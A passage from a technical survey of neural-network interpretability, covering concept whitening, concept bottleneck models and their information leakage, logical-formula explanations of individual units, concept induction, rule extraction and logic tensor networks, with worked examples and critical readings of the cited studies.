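where $X_j$ is a set of $n_j$ example images of concept $j$. The airplane examples should then activate channel 1 as strongly as possible, the bed examples channel 2, and so on.

The new module replaces one batch normalization layer of a trained network, which then needs only one more pass through the training data. The program updates the rotation every 20 batches. The example images can come from another dataset. Chen and colleagues used cropped photographs of objects as examples for networks that classify places. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in all four networks they tried.

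They also measured the average cosine similarity between activations for images of different concepts. It was 0.74 in an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.05 after concept whitening. Adding a loss that trained some channels to classify the concepts, without whitening, left it at about 0.74. That is a bad sign for the interpretive loss, which is similar, because a layer can learn to predict concepts and still represent them in heavily overlapping ways.

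Whitening assigns names to channels in advance, and the names may not fit. The images that most activated the "airplane" channel showed airplanes in layer 16, but in layer 2 they showed white or grey things on a blue background. As Chen and colleagues say, this is a useful discovery about what the early layers use in place of airplanes, but the channel's name would mislead anyone who took it literally. Chen and colleagues also admit that forcing every pair of channels to be uncorrelated may be too strict for concepts that occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky".

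### Concept bottleneck models

A network with concept whitening still has many unnamed channels, and nothing prevents it from making its decisions with those. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, closed off that route. They resize one layer so that it has exactly one unit per concept, train each unit to predict its concept, and let the later layers see nothing else:

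$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

They compare three ways to train the two parts. In joint training, a single loss covers the final answer and the concepts, with weight $\lambda$ on the concepts. In sequential training, $g$ learns the concepts before $f$ learns to use its outputs. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept values and receives $g$'s predictions only when the model is in use.

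The joint loss is similar to Dong and colleagues' loss, but their topic predictions are made on a side branch. Changing a prediction from "no dog" to "dog" has no effect on the caption, which is why they had to trace the topic back to units. In a bottleneck model, the concepts are the input to everything that follows, so a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur can set the bone spur unit to "no" and get a new answer.

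Koh and colleagues tested this on knee x-rays and bird photographs. For the x-rays, the concepts were ten clinical signs and the answer was a severity grade. For the birds, the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the answer was one of 200 species. On x-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 grades, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. On birds it did worse, misidentifying the species in 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. When the researchers pasted the birds onto unfamiliar backgrounds, the joint model did better, with 48.2% wrong against 62.7%.

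The concept units got 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for concept probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations of an ordinary network. This supports Dong and colleagues' argument that it is better to train for known concepts than to hope to find them later.

Replacing two predicted signs with their true values lowered the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues gave the concepts very little weight in joint training, supplying true values made the answers slightly worse. The later layers evidently relied on something in those units other than the concepts.

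### Information that leaks through concept units

A concept unit usually outputs a number rather than a yes or no, so it can also carry other information. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) examined which image features the concept predictions depended on and found none that matched the concepts' meaning.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained two units to detect handwritten 4s and 5s, then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones from those units' outputs alone. None of the training or test images showed a 4 or a 5, so both units should always have output "no". That answer doesn't indicate whether a digit is odd or even, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

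The outputs were all close to "no" but not identical. Suppose the "is 4" unit gives 0.003 for most 9s and 0.001 for most 0s. A person would read both as "no", but a network can learn that 0.003 suggests an odd digit. In fact, the outputs roughly followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The concept units had finished learning before the second task began, so joint training can't be the only cause of leakage.

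The problem is worse when the model lacks units for some of the concepts it needs. In another test, the answer depended on three independent concepts, and Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model units for only two. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875 (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one). The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third concept. When the model had a spare unit for the missing concept, that unit didn't reliably learn it.

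Concept whitening also leaked information. Each channel produces a map of activations for each image, but the purity check reduces that map to one number and misses the other information in it. Two channels can also carry information about each other even when they are uncorrelated.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains beyond the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. For the digits, that is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells you about another. A unit's output $\hat c$ leaks information about the answer $y$ if

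$$I(\hat c;\, y) > I(c;\, y)$$

where $c$ is the concept's true value. They define leakage between concepts in the same way, and report that their scores predict well how models respond to corrections.

They illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts like tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may learn to store signs of spread in the "tumour grade" unit. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. Checking the unit's accuracy may not reveal this, because a unit can predict its concept well while also carrying other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a unit for "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team,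 because this helps the model predict "male".

### Closing the leak, or living with it

The obvious remedy is to round each output to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this brought accuracy back to about 50% on data where the concepts were useless for the task. Parisini and colleagues hold that models with rounded outputs and independent training cannot leak. I think that is slightly too strong, since mistakes can carry information. For example, if the "is 4" unit wrongly outputs "yes" for a few 9s, "yes" becomes a sign of an odd digit. Mahinpei and colleagues worry that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount about an image. By Parisini and colleagues' definition this isn't leakage, because the true values would reveal just as much.

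Other remedies for leakage change the training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes also training a model to predict each concept's internal representation from the concept alone, which discourages extra content in the representation. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce leakage by adding unnamed units. It also reports that leakage is reduced by energy-based models, which score how well an image, its concepts and an answer fit together.

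A model can have a low leakage score, though, even when its concepts don't explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for an energy-based model and 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck model, from one run of each. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses only the listed ones will be too inaccurate for anyone to want. He tested this on bird species classification with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified the species correctly 47.61% of the time. A hybrid with 500 additional unnamed units did so 73.31% of the time, and its concept predictions were almost as accurate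 as the first model's.

Normally, correcting the concept units would not affect such a model's answers, because the unnamed units can supply the information it needs. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this with an additional loss, which penalises the model during training if its answer is still wrong after the concept units are overwritten with their true values. The simplest way to reduce this loss is to base the answer on the concept units as far as possible and use the unnamed units for the rest. The hybrid trained this way improved when it received true concept values. For each species, he also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid and in the model without leakage. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as for two training runs of the model without leakage (4.45). Without the additional loss, only 2.01 were the same.

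This is good evidence that a model with leakage can still be corrected. It is less useful to someone who wants to predict the model's answer from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can be fully explained by an incomplete list of concepts. But a model without leakage bases its answer only on the listed concepts, even if that answer is wrong more than half the time, whereas the hybrid's answer may depend on any of 500 unnamed units. The better choice depends on whether the user mainly wants to correct the model or to predict its answers.

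### Tests with people

Koh and colleagues simulated their corrections with a program that always supplied the true concept. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of user study that Dong and colleagues lacked. Their 705 participants either classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent or sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each model had six concepts, and the researchers chose the items so that the model was right on 80% of them.

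| Help from the model | Emails sorted correctly | Sparrows sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing concepts was better than having no help, but its overall advantage over seeing only the answer was not statistically significant in either task. People mostly used the corrections as intended. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right.

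About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, a barely statistically significant improvement over the 79% for people who saw only the answer. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who made changes may have been more motivated already, although excluding the others made no difference for emails. They suggest that corrections help most when the task is hard for people but the concepts are easy to see, as with a sparrow's striped chest. Email concepts such as "time pressure" are more a matter of opinion.

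The sparrow study also had unusually clean concept labels. The bird dataset assigns attributes by species, so it can list a striped breast for a bird photographed from behind. Bogani and colleagues picked test photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand.

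## Describing units by logical formulas

A bottleneck model is designed to have a unit for each concept, but training an ordinary network may produce a unit that no single word describes. For example, unit 483 in the last convolutional layer of one ResNet-18 responds to water that isn't blue. Broden has labels for "water", "river" and "blue" but none for muddy or grey water, and labelling the unit "water" would wrongly suggest that it responds to a blue swimming pool.

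Logic offers two ways around this. A formula such as "water AND NOT blue" can describe the unit with words already on the list. Background knowledge can also show what a unit's many triggers have in common. If a unit responds to cats and tigers, a database that records both as felines supplies a label for both.

### Combining concept masks

Mu and Andreas combine Network Dissection's labelled regions pixel by pixel. The mask for "water AND NOT blue" contains every pixel labelled "water" but not "blue", and its score is its IoU with the unit's active region.

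Suppose a tiny picture of a river has 24 pixels.

| What the pixels show | Number of pixels | Pixels where the unit is active |
|---|---|---|
| Brown water | 4 | 3 |
| Blue water | 4 | 0 |
| Blue sky | 4 | 0 |
| Grass | 11 | 0 |
| Bucket | 1 | 1 |

The unit is active on four pixels. The mask for "water" has eight pixels and shares three with the active region, so its IoU is 3/(8 + 4 − 3) = 0.33. The mask for "water AND NOT blue" has four pixels and shares the same number with the active region, so its IoU is 3/(4 + 4 − 3) = 0.60. Adding "OR bucket" raises the IoU to 4/5 = 0.80. But if the unit responded to the bucket by accident, the longest formula describes the unit less well than the one before it.

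Mu and Andreas use 1,105 concepts and three connectives (AND, OR, AND NOT) in their experiment, which gives about 12 billion formulas of three concepts. That is too many to score, so they use beam search. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these to every other concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

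The search covered all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. For unit 106, the best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, scores 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general, which would be hard to guess from "bullring". The gain is much smaller for unit 483, from 0.14 with "water" to 0.16 with "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

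Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as several kinds of tower. Another 28 responded to something recognisable for which Broden has no word, so a person still had to look at the images and find the right one. For example, one unit had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and all three have vertical rails. Only ten units had formulas of the "water AND NOT blue" kind, which best motivates the method.

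### Why a longer formula may explain nothing

Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best possible score, because the short ones remain available, so only the size of an increase can count as evidence. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, point out that the highest possible IoU would approach 1 if length were unlimited. Such a formula would amount to a list of the places where the unit was active. Mu and Andreas stopped at ten concepts because longer formulas gained little, and later work mostly stops at three to keep formulas readable.

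Mu and Andreas found that the better a formula fits a unit, the more accurate the network tends to be on the images that activate that unit (a correlation of 0.31). They also used formulas to choose image patches that changed the network's answers in predictable ways when pasted into photographs. But for a network that compares pairs of sentences, they found a correlation of −0.60. The units that simple formulas described best relied on crude cues, such as whether certain words appeared. A good fit therefore doesn't mean that a unit is useful or has learned the right thing.

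### How often beam search missed the best formula

Beam search drops any concept that scores badly by itself, even if it would score well in combination with another. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the ten pixels that show red walls. If red things cover 100 pixels and walls cover 200, "red" scores 0.10 and "wall" scores 0.05, but "red AND wall" would score 1. A program that keeps five formulas will never try the pair if five other concepts score above 0.10.

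La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that uses upper and lower limits to guarantee that it finds the best formula. If one mask covers 30 of a unit's active pixels and another covers 20, joining them with OR covers between 30 and 50, and joining them with AND covers at most 20. The program can calculate this without processing the images again. From these limits, it calculates the highest and lowest IoU that a formula could reach, including after more concepts are added. If one formula is certain to lead to at least 0.08 and another can never exceed 0.07, the program discards the second. It continues with the most promising remaining formula until there are none left to check. The upper limits are never too low, so the program can't discard the best formula.

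The limits become exact when concepts don't overlap. The search took 0.08 seconds per unit with 25 non-overlapping concepts in street scenes, but 96 minutes with Broden, where labels often overlap. Mu and Andreas' beam search took slightly longer, but a beam search guided by the new limits took about two minutes.

La Rosa and Gilpin then compared the best formulas with those from beam search, using Broden and a maximum of three concepts.

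| Network | Units where beam search missed the best formula | Average IoU for those units, beam search | Average IoU for those units, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The misses were frequent in two of the three networks but small in all of them, so earlier conclusions about average scores still hold. The exact wording of a single unit's formula is less reliable. Most of the misses involved different concepts, often joined by AND or AND NOT.

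In some cases the two formulas had the same concepts and the same score but different meanings. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supports that suggestion. The new search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, where there are images to test it.

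The "best" formula is also limited to those that use each concept only once and add concepts one at a time, so it couldn't be "(cat AND white) OR (dog AND black)", even with four concepts allowed.

### Weaker activations and masks drawn by a model

Mu and Andreas' formulas describe only the highest 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) argue in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that this leaves the description incomplete. They use clustering to divide a unit's activations into several ranges and search for a formula for each. For example, a unit might have the formula "tail" for its strongest activations and "cat OR dog" for weaker ones.

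These methods still require images in which people have outlined every concept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human outlines with masks from CAT-Seg, a model that takes a list of words and assigns one of them to each pixel. The user can supply several lists, such as one of whole objects and another of parts, and can add words after seeing the first results. The program then recomputes only the masks for the list that changed.

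They compared three kinds of mask on the 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on places, with up to three concepts per formula and five activation ranges. These are the average IoU scores for the lowest and highest ranges.

| Source of the masks | Lowest activations | Highest activations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.219 | 0.070 |
| A model with a fixed list of concepts | 0.215 | 0.065 |
| CAT-Seg, with concepts supplied as text | 0.212 | 0.079 |

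Formulas found with model-made masks fit about as well as those found with human-made masks, so the method can be used on image collections that have no human-made masks. The search selects whichever formula best fits the masks it is given, so CAT-Seg's slightly higher score in the last column doesn't show that its masks are more accurate. CAT-Seg also labels pixels only with words from the user's list, so it can mislabel them when the right word is missing.

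The high scores in the column for the lowest activations may only reflect the size of that range. If a range of activations covers half of all pixels and an unrelated concept also covers half, their IoU will be about 0.33 by chance. This makes scores from ranges of different sizes hard to compare.

### Using WordNet to find broader concepts

Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, use background knowledge to extend the list of concepts. Working at the University of Pisa, they linked Broden's object labels to WordNet, a database of English words that records, among other things, that a cat is a feline and a feline is an animal. Every pixel labelled "cat" or "dog" must then also show an animal, so the mask for "animal" is the union of the masks for everything below it in the hierarchy:

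$$L_{\mathrm{animal}}(x) = L_{\mathrm{cat}}(x) \cup L_{\mathrm{dog}}(x) \cup \dots$$

Adding broader concepts turned 672 labels into 1,177 concepts without any new outlines. Suppose cats and dogs cover 300 pixels each and a unit is active on 100 pixels of each. "Cat" scores 100/(300 + 200 − 100) = 0.25, while "animal" scores 200/600 = 0.33. "Cat OR dog" would score the same as "animal", but "animal" also implies that the unit should respond to horses. Broader concepts made up a large share of those that passed the IoU test in Massidda and Bacciu's experiments.

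They also propose a different score, the share of a concept's pixels on which the unit is active:

$$\sigma_L = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |L_c(x)|}$$

Activity outside the concept doesn't reduce this score, so a unit with several unrelated triggers can score well on each, and a unit that was active on every pixel would score 1 for every concept. For one ResNet-18 unit, the best concept was "house" by IoU (0.098) but "bandstand" by the new measure (0.631), followed by "pavilion" and "shed". These concepts are more specific than "house", but their scores don't measure how often the unit is active elsewhere.

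Massidda and Bacciu then use the hierarchy to connect units in different layers. They link a unit to one in a later layer if their concepts are close together in WordNet, and call a connected group a circuit. One circuit in AlexNet has 27 units with six clothing concepts, such as "shirt" and "sweater". Deleting all 27 lowered the network's top-five accuracy (how often the right answer is among its top five) by 8 percentage points on clothing stores and 5 on dressing rooms, but hardly affected most kinds of place. Deleting only the units for "jersey", the most common concept in the circuit, lowered accuracy less but across a wider range of places, with hardware stores and castles among the five largest losses.

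The losses fell on related places, which is good evidence that the names have something to do with what these units contribute. The comparison with "jersey" is less informative, because it deletes fewer units and so should do less damage anyway. Deleting 27 units with unrelated names would have been a fairer comparison. Massidda and Bacciu used a similar control in another test, on weighted combinations of units that they had trained to detect concepts. Combinations for similar concepts tended to strengthen one another from layer to layer. When the researchers shuffled the concepts, the average influence fell to zero.

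### Concept induction

Concept induction uses whole images instead of outlines. A program receives positive examples $P$, negative examples $N$ and a knowledge base $K$. It looks for a description $E$ that, according to the knowledge base, is true of all the positive examples and none of the negative ones:

$$K \models E(p)\ \text{for every } p \in P, \qquad K \not\models E(n)\ \text{for every } n \in N$$

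The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies". The descriptions are written in description logic, a family of languages for defining classes of things. Most of these languages can be translated into first-order logic. If no description separates the examples perfectly, the program returns the best approximations.

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, applied this to a ResNet50V2 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways. They examined the 64 units of a fully connected layer near the end of the network. For each unit, they used images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum as positive examples and images that reached at most 20% as negative examples. Their knowledge base was a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia.

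Most of the two million classes in that hierarchy are never used, because the program links an image to the hierarchy only through the names of the objects that people listed for that image. A class can describe an image only if it contains one of those objects. The knowledge base contains only the hierarchy, so the labels are logically simple, either one class ("skyscraper") or two joined by "and" ("teapot and saucepan").

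The program ranks descriptions by coverage, the share of all examples that a description puts on the correct side:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(E) = \frac{\text{positives that fit } E + \text{negatives that don't}}{\text{all examples}}$$

With ten positive and 90 negative examples, a description that fits nothing has a coverage of 0.90, so high coverage is weak evidence for a description when most examples are negative. One unit's label, "plank and casserole", had a coverage of 0.998, but in a later test only 4% of new images of planks and casseroles activated the unit.

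That later test is the best part of the method. Dalal and colleagues treat each label as a hypothesis and search Google Images for it. They count the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images they find activate the unit. For example, unit 1 was labelled "crosswalk", and 165 of the 186 new images found with that search term (89%) activated it, which confirmed the label. They confirmed labels for 20 of the 64 units. They then used images held back from this step to check whether each unit was more active for its own label than for the others. This was true for 19 of the 20 labels, all except "building".

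It isn't clear how active a unit had to be to count as activated. The 2023 paper gives the cut-off as 80% of the unit's maximum, which for unit 1 is 8.72. It reports that 43 of 47 held-out crosswalk images reached this level, but also that their median activation was 4.13, and these can't both be true. A later paper on the same experiment gives the same counts and says only that the images activated the unit. The counts probably include much weaker activations, which would make a label far easier to confirm.

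The 80% rule also does not account for how often other images activate the unit. Unit 16, labelled "mountain and bushes", was active for all of its held-back images and only 25% of the others, so its activity is informative. Unit 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip that divides a highway), was active for 98% of its own images but also for 85% of the others, so its activity provides very little information about the photograph. Even the crosswalk unit was active for 29% of other images, many of which showed other parts of roads.

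In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) compared concept induction with CLIP-Dissect and the language model GPT-4 as sources of labels for the same 64 units. GPT-4 received lists of the objects in the positive and negative images and named what distinguished the two groups.

| Source of labels | Units with confirmed labels | Different labels among them | Units that passed the final test |
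|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best because it produced the largest number of different labels. But GPT-4 explained more units, even though it received far fewer negative examples. Repeated labels aren't necessarily a fault, since two units can respond to the same thing. A clearer advantage of concept induction is that a person can check why it proposed a label by looking up which objects appear in which images.

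### Testing formulas on farm and flower photographs

The Wikipedia labels name objects, so they are of little use for units that respond to textures or edges. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) replaced them with measurements. Earlier work had shown that networks trained on plant photographs can often classify a 20-by-20-pixel patch, mostly background, more accurately than chance. The new study looked for formulas that describe what activates units when the input is such a patch.

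The program measures properties such as edge strength and texture coarseness, and divides each measurement into intervals. A formula specifies which intervals a patch's measurements must fall into, for instance "the response of a certain texture filter is between 0.105 and 0.150". The researchers used 70% of the patches to find formulas and the rest to test them. They counted a pairing of a unit with a family of measurements as validated if the patches that fit the formula activated the unit more, and the difference was statistically significant and at least medium in size.

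The study covered four network designs, three depths, five datasets and five patch positions. The researchers validated 13,164 (27.4%) of the 48,013 pairs they could test. The average validation rate was 40.2% in middle layers, 26.9% in later ones and 12.0% in the deepest. Edge measurements had the highest rate, at 64.5%, compared with 8.5% for measurements of segmented objects.

The paper suggests that networks represent background properties most strongly at intermediate depths. The choice of measurements could also produce this pattern, since most of them describe edges and textures, while Zhou and colleagues had found that units in later layers respond more often to objects and scenes. A deep unit that detects leaves might fail every test here because the formulas have no term for leaves.

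The researchers also asked whether networks that rely more on background have more units with validated formulas. The table's middle column gives reliance on background, measured as how far accuracy on patches exceeded chance. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Dataset | Accuracy on patches above chance (percentage points) | Pairs validated |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |
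| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford-102 flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |

The validation rate shows no sign of rising with accuracy on the patches. The flower networks could barely classify the patches, yet their validation rate was higher than the rates for Cassava and OpenSprayer. A validated formula shows that a unit responds to some property of the background, but later layers may not use that response. Counting such units is therefore a poor way to detect a network that depends on background.

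### From labelled units to rules for the whole network

Rule extraction tries to describe what the network does with its units. A program first turns each unit's activation for an image into true or false by comparing it with a threshold. It then searches for rules that reproduce the network's answers from these truth values, such as

$$\mathrm{unit}_{12}(x) \land \neg\,\mathrm{unit}_{40}(x) \to \mathrm{Bathroom}(x)$$

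ERIC and NeSyFOLD extract logical rules from convolutional networks. For example, a rule might classify a picture as a bathroom when unit 12 is active and unit 40 is not. If unit 12 has the label "toilet" and unit 40 has the label "bed", a person can read the rule as "a picture with a toilet and no bed shows a bathroom". ERIC can chain rules across several layers, but it loses some information with each layer. NeSyFOLD replaces the layers after the last convolutional one with its rules, so people can read the resulting classifier's final decisions.

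The extracted rules can be measured by their fidelity, the share of images on which they give the same answer as the network, and by their accuracy, the share on which they give the correct answer. Good accuracy doesn't show that the rules describe the network, because the two measures can differ considerably. If a network is right on 90 of 100 images and the rules agree with it on 90, the rules could be right on as few as 80 or as many as 100, depending on where they disagree.

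Neither the fidelity nor the accuracy of the rules tests whether the names are correct. The program computes both measures from the activations of unit 12, so changing "toilet" to "tree" throughout would not affect them.

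## Logic tensor networks: learning under logical rules

With a logic tensor network (LTN), people write logical rules first, then train the network until its outputs make the rules as true as possible. Rule extraction works in the opposite direction, starting with a trained network and searching for rules that match it.

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, proposed the framework because knowledge about one object often bears on another. If one region of a photograph shows a tail, and the tail is part of the object in a second region, that object is probably an animal, even if nobody has labelled it. A classifier that learns only from labels cannot use such knowledge. An LTN represents both the label "this is a cat" and the rule "every cat has a tail" as formulas, and trains on them together. It can then use the rules to draw conclusions where examples are missing,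 and correct wrong conclusions using the examples.

Using one language for both also lets someone who can't tell whether region $b$ shows a cat or a dog add $\mathrm{Cat}(b) \lor \mathrm{Dog}(b)$ to the training data. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), the fullest account of the framework, illustrates this kind of partial label with handwritten digits. Each predicate also keeps its name after training, so a user can write a new formula and ask how true it is.

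### Turning symbols into numbers

The logic behind LTNs, called Real Logic, has the usual symbols of first-order logic but ties each of them to real numbers. The link between symbols and numbers is the grounding, written $\mathcal{G}$. If every object has $n$ numerical features, a grounding assigns

$$\mathcal{G}(c) \in \mathbb{R}^n, \qquad \mathcal{G}(f): \mathbb{R}^{mn} \to \mathbb{R}^n, \qquad \mathcal{G}(P): \mathbb{R}^{mn} \to [0,1]$$

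Logic tensor networks represent a constant $c$, which names one object, as a vector of $n$ numbers. They represent a function symbol $f$ that applies to $m$ objects as a function that takes the objects' $m$ vectors and returns a new vector. They represent a predicate $P$ as a function that takes $m$ vectors and returns a truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). To compute the truth value of $\mathrm{Cat}(b)$, the program applies the function for Cat to the vector for $b$.

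In Donadello and colleagues' work on images, the objects are bounding boxes, the rectangles that an object detector draws around things in a photograph. Their detector is Fast R-CNN, a convolutional network. It gives each box a score for every class, and these scores and the coordinates of two opposite corners make up the vector:

$$\mathcal{G}(b) = \langle \mathrm{class}(C_1,b),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{class}(C_{59},b),\ x_0,\ y_0,\ x_1,\ y_1 \rangle$$

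Each box has 63 numbers, made up of four coordinates and a score for each of 59 classes, 20 for whole objects and 39 for parts. The LTN receives only these numbers and no pixels, so if the detector draws no box around a tail, the rules about tails cannot recover it.

Donadello and colleagues learn the functions for the LTN's predicates and use handwritten functions as a baseline. A simple handwritten version could set $\mathrm{Cat}(b)$ to 1 whenever the cat score is the highest of the 59, and $\mathrm{partOf}(t,b)$ to the share of box $t$ that lies inside box $b$. A bird perched in front of a cat would then count as part of the cat. Their more careful baseline also checks whether the two classes can be part and whole.

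Each learned predicate has the form of a neural tensor network. The program joins the vectors of the predicate's objects into one long vector $\mathbf{v}$ and computes

$$\mathcal{G}(P)(\mathbf{v}) = \sigma\Bigl(u^{\top} \tanh\bigl(\mathbf{v}^{\top} W^{[1:k]}\, \mathbf{v} + V\mathbf{v} + B\bigr)\Bigr)$$

$W^{[1:k]}$ is a stack of $k$ square tables of weights. For each table, the program multiplies every pair of numbers in $\mathbf{v}$, weights the products and adds them up, giving one number per table. $V\mathbf{v}$ adds ordinary weighted sums of the features, and $B$ adds constants. The function $\tanh$ squeezes each of the $k$ results into the range from −1 to 1, $u$ weights them and adds them up, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Every predicate has its own learned $W$, $V$, $B$ and $u$. With $k = 6$, as in the image experiments, Cat has 24,204 weights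 and partOf, whose input contains the features of two boxes, has 96,024.

The products of pairs are useful for relations. Suppose that $\mathbf{v}$ held only two numbers, the tail score of the first box and the cat score of the second, and that the formula were $\sigma(3\tanh(4 v_1 v_2 - 1))$. With scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the truth value of partOf is 0.95. If the tail score falls to 0.1, the truth value drops to 0.14, and even a cat score of 1 would raise it only to 0.17.

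Badreddine and colleagues later allowed any differentiable function as a grounding. A predicate can therefore be a whole image classifier that takes pixels as input, and training on the rules also changes its convolutional layers. The function's structure can also encode a rule. If a softmax layer computes all the class predicates together, their values add up to 1, so no box can be fully a cat and fully a dog, even without an explicit rule against it.

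### Learning as making formulas true

The knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$ contains facts and general rules. The facts come from labels, such as $\mathrm{Cat}(b)$, $\neg\mathrm{Tail}(b)$ and $\mathrm{partOf}(t,b)$. Donadello and colleagues' general rules concern parts and wholes, and people can get them from sources such as WordNet. These are some of their examples, with the part always named first:

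| Rule | In words |
|---|---|
| $\forall x \forall y\,(\mathrm{partOf}(x,y) \to \neg\mathrm{partOf}(y,x))$ | Two things are never parts of each other |
| $\forall x \forall y\,(\mathrm{Cat}(x) \land \mathrm{partOf}(y,x) \to \mathrm{Tail}(y) \lor \mathrm{Muzzle}(y))$ | Every part of a cat is a tail or a muzzle |
| $\forall x \forall y\,(\mathrm{Cat}(x) \to \neg\mathrm{partOf}(x,y))$ | A cat is not part of anything else |
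| $\forall x \forall y\,(\mathrm{Tail}(x) \to \neg\mathrm{partOf}(y,x))$ | A tail has no parts |

In the 2017 paper, the second rule reverses part and whole, the same mistake as in the rule that every cat has a tail. As printed, the tail rule and the third rule here can both be fully true only if there are no cats.

Learning means finding the grounding that makes the conjunction of all the formulas, the facts and the rules together, as true as possible:

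$$\mathcal{G}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{G}}\ \mathcal{G}\Bigl(\bigwedge_{\phi \in \mathcal{K}} \phi\Bigr)$$

For images, training changes only the weights inside the predicates, and the vectors of the boxes stay fixed. The program computes how true each basic claim is, combines these values into a truth value for each formula, and combines the formulas' values into one number, the satisfaction of the knowledge base. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that number and moves each weight slightly in the direction that raises it. Donadello and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 rounds of training.

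Serafini and d'Avila Garcez call the problem "best satisfiability" because satisfying every formula may be impossible. Their first example concerns 14 people, some of whom smoke. The knowledge base states that $a$ smokes, that $a$ and $b$ are friends, that $b$ does not smoke, and that friends of smokers smoke. These statements contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so no useful conclusion can be drawn. An LTN instead tries to satisfy the formulas as closely as possible. In the 2016 version, each formula came with an interval for its truth value, and the loss was the distance from that interval. If a rule's truth value should have been at least 0.8 but was only 0.6, the rule added 0.2 to the loss. The people in this example had no features, so the LTN had to learn their vectors as well.

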